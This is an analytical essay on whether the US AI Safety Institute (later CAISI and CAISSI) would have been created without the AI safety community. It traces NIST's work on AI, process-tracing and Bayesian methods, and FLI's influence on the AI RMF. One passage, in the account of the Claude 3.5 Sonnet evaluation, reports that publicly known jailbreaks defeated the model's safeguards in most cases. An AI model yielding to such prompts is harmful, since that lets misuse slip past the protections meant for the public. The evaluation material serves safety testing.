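# Would the United States have created its AI Safety Institute without the AI safety community?

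## What the US AI Safety Institute was and what the question asks

The US AI Safety Institute was a federal unit that tested highly capable artificial intelligence models and wrote guidance on managing their risks. President Biden's administration announced it on 1 November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It still exists, but President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

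For years before 2023, a loose community of researchers, advocates and donors had argued that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and some of them wanted models tested for dangerous abilities before release. The institute did roughly that, but this does little to show that the community caused its creation, because officials had other reasons to want such testing, including the sudden success of ChatGPT and the fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks. To find out how much the community mattered, we have to consider the counterfactual, which is whether the United States would have created such a body if people worried about catastrophic AI risk had played no part.

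### A measurement agency takes on AI safety

According to its own history (NIST, 2009), Congress set up NIST in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which hurt industry. NIST now develops measurement methods and standards that others can rely on, and its scientists work on subjects including atomic clocks and computer chips. It has described itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency". It can recommend how to test a product, but it cannot require a company to run the test or block the product from sale. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems.

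Two days after Biden signed EO 14110, a broad executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced the institute while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the UK's AI Safety Summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, especially evaluating the most advanced models. Its specific tasks were more modest, and none required government staff to test a model themselves. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide testing environments for researchers.

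A day later, NIST (2023) described the work in similar terms: benchmarks and guidance for evaluating AI capabilities, test environments, and a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST also promised to work with other agencies on evaluating these capabilities. Judging by the documents from its first week, the institute could easily have become only a standards office. To account for its origins, we have to explain why it became more than that.

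The same notice invited organisations to join a consortium that would support the institute with expertise, data, models and facilities. NIST asked for knowledge of fields such as AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems), human-AI teaming, explainability and economic analysis. More than 600 organisations showed interest and NIST chose about 200, according to TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*. Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024. Its tasks, which NIST tied to the executive order, included developing guidelines for risk management, capability evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). By June the consortium had more than 280 members.

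The consortium's first membership list, from NIST (2024), includes Bank of America, Deere & Company, Pfizer and the New York Public Library. It also includes groups that work largely on catastrophic risk from AI, such as METR (a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do), Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Even on a generous count, such groups are a small fraction of the list, and all of them joined after the government had announced the institute. Membership is therefore weak evidence about who caused the institute to be created. NIST has since dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, as MLex reported in *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members*.

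### How testing differs from guidance

NIST announced in February 2024 that Raimondo had named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Kelly came from the White House National Economic Council and Tabassi from NIST. By the summer Kelly was describing a more hands-on body than the one in the November announcement. In *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), a joint presentation with Tabassi in June, Kelly divided the institute's work into testing, guidance and research. For testing, the government would build a new capability to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) directly, starting with abilities that could threaten national security. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kelly admitted that this mixture of work was odd for a government body.

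On 26 July 2024 the institute issued draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It set out seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and the public had 45 days to comment. The guidance was voluntary for developers, and customers could use it to question a supplier. Writing such guidance requires expert drafters and patience but no access to unreleased models, and NIST had long experience of this work.

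A test for dangerous capabilities has the narrower purpose of checking whether a particular model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the procedure in the technical report on their first joint test. Evaluators give the model a task and a set of software tools. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action. The evaluators' software runs that action in a sealed-off virtual computer and returns the result to the model, which then proposes its next step. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of attempts. Staff first try the procedure on practice tasks and correct faults in the prompts and the environment, then run and score the full set of tasks.

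Testing frontier models requires engineers, specialists in biology and hacking, and, to get results before release, a company willing to share its model early. A non-regulatory agency has to obtain that early access by agreement. A testing body is therefore much harder to set up than an office that writes guidance, and it is the part of the institute whose origin most needs explaining.

### The first agreements and tests

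On 29 August 2024, the institute signed memoranda of understanding with two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that each company had agreed to a framework for giving the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. A month earlier, Kelly had told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on tests.

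The institute published its first evaluation of a frontier model on 19 November. It and its UK counterpart had each run their own tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The US results, reported in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, were not alarming on capability but were poor on safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. It did worse than human experts on most of the biology questions, though with specialist software it sometimes beat them. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, defeated its safeguards in most cases.

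Anthropic saw initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, and the public saw them four weeks later. US AISI and UK AISI warned against reading the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit for release. The institute could inform a company's release decision but had no power to make it.

A second evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, appeared on 18 December. The model solved 45% of the 40 hacking challenges. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This matters to the counterfactual because it shows that the government already employed people with some of the knowledge such tests require.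 Some of the institute's other testing did not assess dangers. In October and November 2024, it ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 with the UK and Singapore, mainly to learn how to test jointly, according to NIST.

### Timeline

- April 2023: The UK government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the forerunner of its own AI Safety Institute.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments on safety testing and other matters at the White House.
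- 26 October 2023: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces the UK AI Safety Institute.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs EO 14110.
- 1 November 2023: The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- 2 November 2023: NIST invites organisations to join the consortium.
- 7 February 2024: Raimondo names Kelly and Tabassi to lead the institute.
- 8 February 2024: Raimondo launches the consortium.
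- April 2024: The US and UK governments agree to develop safety tests together.
- 21 May 2024: Raimondo releases the institute's strategic vision and plans for a network of such institutes.
- 26 July 2024: The institute publishes its draft guidance on misuse.
- 29 August 2024: The institute announces its access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 19 November 2024: The US and UK institutes publish their test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
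- 18 December 2024: The two institutes publish their test of o1.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes EO 14110.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces that the institute will become CAISI.
- June 2026: Trump signs EO 14409, which sets up a voluntary, partly classified assessment of frontier models.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".
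- By 28 October 2026: CAISI has become CAISSI.

The June 2025 date comes from MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The last entry is less exact because it relies on FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which called the centre "recently renamed" on 28 October 2026. The change fits the September order, which covers official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

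### Four questions in one

"Would the institute have existed anyway?" runs together several questions, and evidence that settles one may leave the others open.

Whether the institute would have existed without the AI safety community depends on what counts as an AI Safety Institute. If any federal office responsible for AI safety counts, a NIST team writing guidance on generative AI would be enough. If the body must test frontier models itself, it would exist in far fewer of the alternative histories one can imagine.

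The question also covers timing, because without the AI safety community the government might still have built a testing body, but years later. AI moves fast enough that a two-year delay would be a large effect. Trump's order of June 2026 shows that an administration with little sympathy for its predecessor's AI policy also came to want frontier models assessed. But the institute had existed for more than two years by then, so the order is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had never existed.

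The institute's form includes the word "safety" in its name, its home inside NIST, its reliance on voluntary access and the dangers it chose to test for. Two of those dangers, hacking and biological weapons, worried security officials long before language models existed. In 2024 the institute also tested whether AI systems could carry out AI development, a concern more characteristic of people who fear that AI progress could run out of control. The current mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks to focus on, but not automated AI development.

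The final question is whether the institute would have lasted without the AI safety community. It outlived both the executive order behind it and the administration that announced it, and NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would continue operating within the agency. The people who help start an institution may not be the ones who sustain it, so its survival needs separate evidence.

### Who counts as the safety community

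The safety community here means the researchers, advocates, funders and placed staff whose main motive is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Placed staff are people who reached government posts through the community's fellowships, grants or recruiting. This definition excludes many people who favoured the institute for other reasons. It excludes the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Data & Society Research Institute, which joined the institute's consortium but work mainly on privacy and the social effects of technology. It also excludes intelligence officials who worry about cyberattacks and NIST scientists who want better measurements.

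Motive is hard to observe, and many people have more than one. In practice it has to be inferred from a person's employer, funder and earlier writing, which will misclassify some people.

Staff of AI companies are the hardest to classify as inside or outside the AI safety community. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, TechRepublic's article on the access agreements, quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praising governments for setting up safety institutes. Clark and the other founders left OpenAI largely over safety, so many of them would count as members by motive. But Anthropic also sells frontier models, and a company that does so benefits from voluntary government testing, which can provide evidence of its care and may take the place of stricter rules. An outsider cannot tell how much of Anthropic's support comes from concern about safety and how much from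 commercial interest.

Counting company staff as part of the community also makes the thought experiment unwieldy. Without safety-minded founders, there would be no Anthropic, which signed one of the two access agreements and supplied the subject of the first published test. OpenAI's founders also spoke of safety in 2015, so ChatGPT might not exist either. The question would then be about a different AI industry, and the origins of an office at NIST would be a detail. Leaving company staff out keeps the question manageable, but it understates the community's influence if those staff pressed for the institute out of conviction.

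### Three versions of the counterfactual

Two people can disagree about whether the institute would have existed anyway because they are subtracting different things.

The mildest version of the question removes only the community's advocacy, meaning its open letters, testimony, briefings for officials and lobbying. Officials who privately share the community's fears keep their jobs, and researchers still publish ways to test models. The institute is most likely to be created in this version, because the government keeps its staff, its technical options and its other reasons to act.

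A stronger version of the question also removes the people whom the community trained, funded or placed in government. Kelly told CSIS that the institute had hired experts from leading safety labs, and its head of safety was Paul Christiano, a researcher well known for work on keeping advanced AI under human control. Other people would have drafted the executive order and filled these posts, but it is much less certain that they would have moved as fast or chosen to test models rather than write about testing. This version therefore casts more doubt on when the institute would have been created and what form it would have taken than on whether it would have existed.

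The most extreme version of the question also removes the community's research on testing models, and the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI lets us check this version almost directly. UK AISI's suite for software, AI development and general reasoning had 14 families of tasks, and just over half of those used to test capabilities came from METR. METR also supplied most of the estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. US AISI relied on public benchmarks from more varied sources. Its biology questions came from LAB-Bench, made by the research non-profit FutureHouse, and its hacking and machine-learning tasks came from Cybench and MLAgentBench, both built by groups at Stanford. For harmful requests it used HarmBench, and researchers at the Center for AI Safety helped lead that benchmark's development. It ran the machine-learning tasks on Inspect, UK AISI's software.

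Without the community's research, the US institute could probably still have tested Claude for biology and hacking in late 2024, but its test of safeguards would have been weaker and its British partner would have had much less to offer. But a list of datasets can't establish where the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities came from. METR, then called ARC Evals, had examined GPT-4 for such abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023, months before the US government had a body that could attempt anything similar.

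Of the community's technical work, the counterfactual has to remove only the research on testing. Christiano also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers and that helped make ChatGPT usable. If all the community's technical work were removed, ChatGPT, which put AI on governments' agendas in 2023, might have arrived later or in a cruder form. That would have changed the political demand for an institute as well as the supply of people and tests.

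## How to test a claim about what would have happened otherwise

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute only once, so nobody can compare many similar decisions made with and without an AI safety community. Historians and political scientists have the same difficulty when they ask why a particular war began or law passed. Many of them use process tracing, in which they reconstruct the steps that led to an event and ask which of several explanations fits the evidence at each step.

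In her well-known work on nuclear weapons, Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States never used them again after 1945. She argued that public horror at their first use had grown into a taboo that policymakers came to share. To make this convincing, she had to show that the horror was real and widespread, and weigh the taboo against other explanations, such as fear of retaliation and the weapons' limited military value.

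### Hoops and smoking guns

Pieces of evidence differ in what they can prove. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts them using a scheme that the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett developed. The scheme classifies each test by whether a hypothesis must pass it to survive, and whether passing is enough to confirm the hypothesis.

A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to be true. If the safety community's proposals caused the institute's creation, they must have reached the responsible officials before those officials made up their minds. Proof that the decision came first would refute the hypothesis, but showing that the proposals arrived in time would support it only weakly, because many other people's proposals did too.

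Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis. For example, a memo in which an official wrote that the department was creating the institute because a safety group had persuaded it to would nearly settle the question. But officials rarely write such things down, so failing to find a memo like that would weaken the hypothesis only slightly.

Collier's scheme also has a weak test, the straw in the wind, which shifts confidence a little either way, and a doubly decisive test, which confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. Collier warned that social scientists can seldom eliminate a hypothesis for good. Mahoney pointed out that a hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw in the wind once there is serious doubt about its result. For example, if no record survives of a meeting between an advocate and an official, they may never have met, or they may have met without anyone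 taking notes.

### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Because evidence comes in every strength, Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the named tests and ask directly how probable the evidence is under each explanation. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds between two hypotheses, H1 and H2, after seeing evidence E:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

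P(E | H1) is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H1 is true than if H2 is true.

In an invented example, a researcher gives even odds to two hypotheses, that input from the AI safety community was necessary for the institute and that it made no difference. The researcher then finds an early government draft that copies a paragraph from a safety group's proposal. The chance of finding such a draft is 0.2 if the input was necessary and 0.05 if it made no difference. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and the probability that the input was necessary rises from 50% to 80%. A sceptic's probability would rise from 10% to about 31%. If the researcher searches and finds no such draft, the ratio is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, and the probability falls only from 50% to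 46%.

Bennett had used the same two probabilities, 0.2 and 0.05, to illustrate a smoking gun. Fairfield and Charman thought a ratio of 4 was far too weak to count as one, and suggested that decisive evidence should be about a thousand times more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival.

An example from Fairfield and Charman shows why the choice of rival explanation matters. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield attributed this to the president's public dare to the opposition to support the change, made during an election campaign about inequality. Government insiders said their coalition had considered ending the subsidy several times before but had always given up because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony a thousand times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under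 one that credited Chile's consensual institutions, since those institutions had been there all along. But the testimony was only about twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under another possible one, that the right's wealthy supporters had less money at stake by 2005. Evidence for the safety community's influence likewise needs to be compared against a specific alternative explanation.

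Fairfield and Charman treat an interview as evidence that a certain person said a certain thing, and they ask how likely the person would be to say it if it were false. Chilean officials who credited the president's challenge were also flattering their own government, so Fairfield and Charman gave their statements a ratio of only 10. They counted two such interviews as one piece of evidence, because the officials had surely talked to each other. Interviews about the institute raise the same problems. Safety advocates have reasons to claim credit for it, officials have reasons to present it as their own idea, and five advocates who tell the same story may have got it from one another.

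Fairfield and Charman admit that nobody has a reliable way to turn a memo or an interview into a number, and false precision can hide the vagueness it was meant to remove. Their appendix on this one reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered four cases. Political scientists still argue about whether the effort is worthwhile, and *Understanding Bayesianism* is a reply to the doubters. For the institute, the method is most useful for finding where two people disagree, which may be in their starting odds or in how they read the same document.

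### Contributing to an event and being necessary for it

Even if all this work establishes a clear chain of events from a safety group's proposal to the institute, that would show only that the group contributed, not that the institute depended on the group. Philosophers have a standard example of the difference. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and smashes it, but Billy's would have smashed it if she hadn't thrown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) calls this pre-emption, because one cause acts before a backup can. If both rocks had hit at the same time, each hard enough to break the bottle, it would be a case of overdetermination.

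Either pattern could fit the institute. Security officials or NIST's own scientists might have been about to propose a testing body when someone else's proposal made theirs unnecessary. Or several groups might have pressed for one at the same time, each strongly enough to get it alone. Process tracing is good at reconstructing how the institute was actually created. To decide whether it needed the safety community, we also need to know about proposals that would have been made otherwise. These will have left less evidence, because officials who see that a colleague already has a plan have little reason to write their own.

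Timing also complicates the test. In an example from the encyclopedia, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett held that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. By the same reasoning, a campaign that moved the institute's creation from 2025 to 2023 would explain its date but not its existence, even though the campaigners could truthfully say that the institute would not have been created in 2023 without them.

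Politics also involves luck, so the question may not have a yes-or-no answer. David Lewis, the philosopher whose work shaped this field, allowed that something can be a cause if the event would have been much less likely without it. To use invented figures, the institute might have had a 90% chance of being created with the safety community's input and a 50% chance without it. An honest answer would compare two probabilities in this way.

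Lewis also held that when we imagine a cause away, we should normally keep history unchanged until just before the cause occurred. This is easy for a single letter or briefing. But the safety community had been training people and spreading ideas for years, so removing only its 2023 efforts leaves all its earlier influence in place. This is one reason the three versions of the counterfactual can lead to different answers.

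### Why prepared proposals matter

Whether a backup existed depends partly on who had a plan ready. In a 1984 book on federal policymaking, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why this can matter so much. Governments face many more problems than they can attend to, which Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, treats as the basic fact of policymaking everywhere. Kingdon pictured three streams that flow separately most of the time: problems competing for attention, ideas and solutions that people develop inside and outside government, and political conditions (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*). Occasionally a policy window opens, and someone can then join the three and get a proposal onto the agenda.

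In Kingdon's account, the solution usually exists before officials turn to the problem. A workable proposal can take years or decades to develop and to win acceptance among specialists, while officials' attention may move on quickly. Once the window opens, Kingdon writes, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) therefore advises would-be reformers to prepare solutions before anyone is interested. Kingdon compared such people in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, and Cairney takes this to mean that circumstances usually matter more than the skill of the person exploiting them.

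ChatGPT looks like such a wave. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* examined 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to dramatic events or indicators that pointed to social and ethical concerns. According to Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, groups worried about frontier AI saw a window opening after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and worked hard to use it. Almost two years later, the article concluded that the window had probably been too small for their ambitions.

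On this account, the safety community could have been decisive without creating any of the political demand. If it alone had a worked-out plan for testing frontier models in 2023, then without it the window might have closed with only a promise of guidance. The community's preparation was redundant if NIST or the security agencies also had a plan. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing who had written what by when. The theory doesn't provide that evidence, and critics complain that its users define its terms loosely. Every successful policy had a problem, a proposal and a favourable moment, so a window is easy to find in hindsight.

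### What evaluations of advocacy have found

Foundations spend heavily on advocacy and want to know whether it works. Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt took up this question in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by comparing two American campaigns, for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade system to limit carbon emissions. Both campaigns lasted many years, were well funded and sought support from business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. They also observed that many groups will claim to have been decisive in passing any new law, although no law is the work of one group.

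"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" concludes that evaluating advocacy is a matter of trained judgment and that tracing the effect of a single project is almost impossible. It finds whole fields easier to judge, which helps somewhat here because the question concerns a whole community.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. Statistical methods need many cases, and a campaign aimed at one institution provides too few, as Sharma Waddington et al. (2025) discuss in *What can we learn from qualitative impact evaluations*. In *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, Kane, Levine and colleagues admit that their field has lacked rigorous examples of tracing policy changes back to advocacy. They recommend contribution analysis, in which an evaluator sets out how the advocacy was meant to work and checks each link against the evidence. CECAN's *Clearing the Fog* (2016) reports a broad consensus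 that estimates of an intervention's net effect can't capture everything at work in a policy change. It suggests that evaluators establish whether a clearly defined process of change took place.

That is sensible advice for a foundation, but an evaluator who follows it will learn whether advocates contributed to a policy, not whether the policy would have happened without them. So the published methods are weakest on the question people most want to ask about the institute.

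The choice of cases can also bias the answer. According to BetterEvaluation's *Week 9*, the charity Oxfam GB picks about eight of its campaigns at random each year and has an outsider assess them, which stops it from examining only its successes. People ask who created the AI Safety Institute because it exists, so a fair view of the safety community's power would also count its defeats, such as California's failed AI safety bill, SB 1047.

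### Four hypotheses and what they predict

People can easily read any new document as support for a favourite theory, so the predictions should come before the evidence. Fairfield and Charman also recommend hypotheses that exclude one another. The four below do, because each gives a different answer to the question of what federal office for AI safety would have existed by the end of 2026 without the safety community's input. An office that would have been both late and different counts as late.

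| Hypothesis | Without safety input | What we should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety input was necessary | No office by the end of 2026 | Only people with ties to the safety community proposed such an office, and officials with other motives were indifferent | Officials without such ties had a plan of their own, or similar offices arose abroad with little safety input |
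| It only brought the office forward | An office more than six months later | Other officials wanted something similar but had no draft or deadline, and they acted once a danger became obvious | A finished official plan that predates the input, or indifference even after an obvious danger |
| It changed the form and not the existence | An office within six months, but with different work or priorities | Early official drafts describe an office, and testing or particular dangers enter after safety input | Early drafts that already contain those features |
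| It made no difference | Much the same office within six months | Official drafts contain both the office and its tests before any safety input, and change little afterwards | Changes that follow safety proposals and that nobody else had requested |

The answer may differ for the office and its testing. If NIST would have opened a guidance office in 2023 anyway and begun testing frontier models in 2026, the community changed the form of the office but brought the testing forward by more than two years.

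Some impressive-sounding evidence fits nearly every hypothesis. Advocates would have met officials even if the officials had already decided, so a list of meetings is weak evidence. The fact that safety researchers worked at the institute is better evidence of how it developed than of why it was created. Comparisons with other countries are more useful, but governments copy one another, and a foreign institute that existed because of the safety community would not show what happens without such a community. Dated drafts from inside the government would best distinguish the hypotheses.

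### How long a delay could have been

If safety input only made testing start earlier, we want to know how much earlier. The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured the numbers it uses.

Let h be the yearly rate at which the government would have created a testing body without safety input. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in any year in which the body does not yet exist. Now suppose that an outside shock arrives 2.4 years after November 2023, a date chosen with the events of 2026 in mind, and that it makes the government certain to create the body, which takes another half year. The expected delay in years is then:

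(1 − e^(−2.4h)) / h + 0.5e^(−2.4h)

The chance that there is still no body after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up that chance from zero to 2.4 years gives the average wait before the shock, which is the term (1 − e^(−2.4h)) / h. If there is still no body when the shock arrives, which has probability e^(−2.4h), the government needs another half year, so the formula adds 0.5e^(−2.4h).

If h is 0.3, for instance, the average wait before the shock is 1.71 years. There is a 49% chance that no body exists when the shock comes, which adds 0.24 years to the average and brings the total to 1.95.

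| Yearly rate h | Chance of no body when the shock arrives | Expected delay | Expected delay with no shock (1/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 49% | 1.95 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 9% | 0.95 years | 1 year |

The shock caps the delay at 2.9 years, even if the government would never have acted by itself (h = 0). Two people who estimate h at 0.1 and 1 would disagree about the delay by nine years without a shock, but by only about a year and a half with one.

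A constant rate is a simplification. On Kingdon's theory, the chance of action may have been high in late 2023, while AI had officials' attention, and very low afterwards. A government that missed that window would probably have waited for the shock, which moves the expected delay closer to 2.9 years.

The cap also depends on the shock being certain to produce a testing body. If it had only an even chance of doing so, and otherwise left h at 0.1, the expected delay would be about six years. The shock must also be independent of the safety community. If officials recognised the danger only because the community had spent years explaining it or building tests for it, removing the community would weaken the shock too.

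## NIST's work on AI before the institute

If any part of the government would have created a similar institute without the AI safety community, it was probably NIST. By 2023 the agency had a legal mandate to work on AI, well-regarded guidance and long experience of testing commercial software. When the Commerce Department announced the institute, officials described it as the next step in this work. Raimondo promised to "build on NIST's long history of developing standards", and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the new role would expand the agency's AI efforts, according to MeriTalk. But officials nearly always say something like this when they open a new office in an old agency, so NIST's actual work is better evidence of where it was heading.

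### The mandate from Congress

Trump's first administration gave NIST some of its earliest formal duties on AI, through a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI and a December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 then made AI a permanent part of NIST's job. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021 as part of a large defence bill, overriding a Trump veto that was unrelated to AI.

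The section on NIST, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the agency to support technical standards for trustworthy AI, including ways to test for bias, and to develop a voluntary framework for managing risk. It also allows NIST to support research on the safety, robustness and control of AI systems, develop benchmarks and sign cooperative research agreements. In August 2022 Congress added the power to set up testbeds, including ones that examine what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack.

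NIST therefore didn't need a new law to start testing frontier models. But it could have fulfilled every duty in the section while ignoring frontier models. The section does not mention testing models before release or checking whether they could help someone make a weapon. Congress authorised $64 million for the work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but NIST depended on separate appropriations and was short of money.

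In June 2025, MacKenzie wrote that NIST's work on evaluating and monitoring frontier AI had begun under the first Trump administration. The legal mandate does date from then, but the claim overstates the work NIST was doing. In 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the leading language model of its day, NIST had no programme to test such models for dangerous abilities. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted Trump's second administration to support the institute and so had a reason to present this work as partly Trump's own.

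### How NIST wrote the AI RMF

The Act gave NIST two years to develop the framework that became the AI RMF. NIST asked the public for information in July 2021, held a workshop in October and published a short concept paper in December. It released full drafts in March and August 2022, held two more workshops and issued version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST's list of commenters includes OpenAI and Google, as well as the health company Kaiser Permanente, the arms maker Northrop Grumman and the Recording Industry Association of America.

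NIST's finished *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides managing AI risk into four functions: map, measure, manage and govern. Suppose a hospital is considering buying software that looks for tumours in X-rays. To map the risks, its staff would establish who will use the software, on which patients, and what could go wrong. To measure them, they would test for those problems, for example by checking whether the software misses more tumours in women than in men. To manage them, they would decide which risks to reduce, which to accept and whether to drop the purchase. To govern, the hospital would set policies and responsibilities for this work, such as who may switch the software off.

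In this scheme the hospital or its supplier does all the testing, and each organisation decides for itself how much risk to tolerate. NIST warned in its first full draft that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system. NIST had borrowed the framework's structure from its own Cybersecurity Framework, which businesses already knew. Tabassi told a House committee that the AI RMF had been "exceptionally well-received". This success gave NIST much more reason to write further guidance of the same kind than to start running tests itself.

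### Where the words about catastrophe came from

Safety groups were involved in the AI RMF from its first months, so NIST's early work doesn't show what the government did before the safety community had any influence on it.

One of them was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It answered NIST's 2021 request with ten comments in its *Response to the request for Information*. The first was about AI risks that are unlikely but could be catastrophic "or even existential" for society. FLI wanted NIST to consider how small risks add up when companies deploy AI on a massive scale, and how to keep increasingly powerful AI aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its designers intended. Zaback and Englander (2021) likewise told NIST that government organisations should consider the longer-term risks of very advanced AI.

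NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), published that December, contains much of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s opening paragraph almost word for word, including two identical stretches of 20 words each. NIST removed the reference to existential risk and wrote of "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society". It also cut a mention of "general" AI systems but kept the point about aligning ever more powerful ones. In *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), FLI praised NIST for including catastrophic scenarios and called this an important step to "mainstream these ideas".

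The match is hard to explain unless NIST's drafters were working from FLI's text. Research on advocacy doesn't usually find stronger evidence than this, but it shows influence only on a paragraph of voluntary guidance, two years before the institute.

The influence was also fragile. NIST had dropped the passage by the time it released the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) in March. Three groups asked for it back. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, said the most important thing missing was a discussion of catastrophic risks. A group at Berkeley, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), suggested in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that NIST might simply reinsert the whole passage. Both groups pointed out that NIST's 2012 guide to assessing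 computer security risks already had a rating for "catastrophic" effects. The third group, the Future of Life Institute, also wanted clear guidance on when an organisation should stop developing an AI system or decide not to deploy it.

NIST's second draft, published on 18 August 2022, did not restore the old passage but included a new one that addressed both requests. NIST now advised organisations to stop development and deployment safely if catastrophic risks were present, or severe harm was occurring or imminent, until they had reduced the risk. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), Barrett's group urged NIST to keep the new passage, and NIST did. In the final version, development and deployment of such a system "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed".

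It was striking for a US government agency to publish this in January 2023, two months before FLI's open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. The timing suggests that the safety groups' comments helped produce NIST's text, though the groups probably deserve more credit for the word "catastrophic" than for the idea of stopping, which was in NIST's drafts before they complained. The concept paper had listed halting development among the possible outcomes of mapping risks, and the March draft had acknowledged that for some systems the question was whether to build them at all.

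FLI's original wording also seems to have influenced the final text. FLI had written about effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". In its executive summary, NIST wrote that AI risks can be long-term or short-term, likely or unlikely, "systemic or localized", and large or small in their impact. The four ideas appear in the same order, but NIST paired each with its opposite, turning FLI's warning about one kind of danger into a neutral description of AI risks in general. NIST did not restore the sentence about aligning ever more powerful AI.

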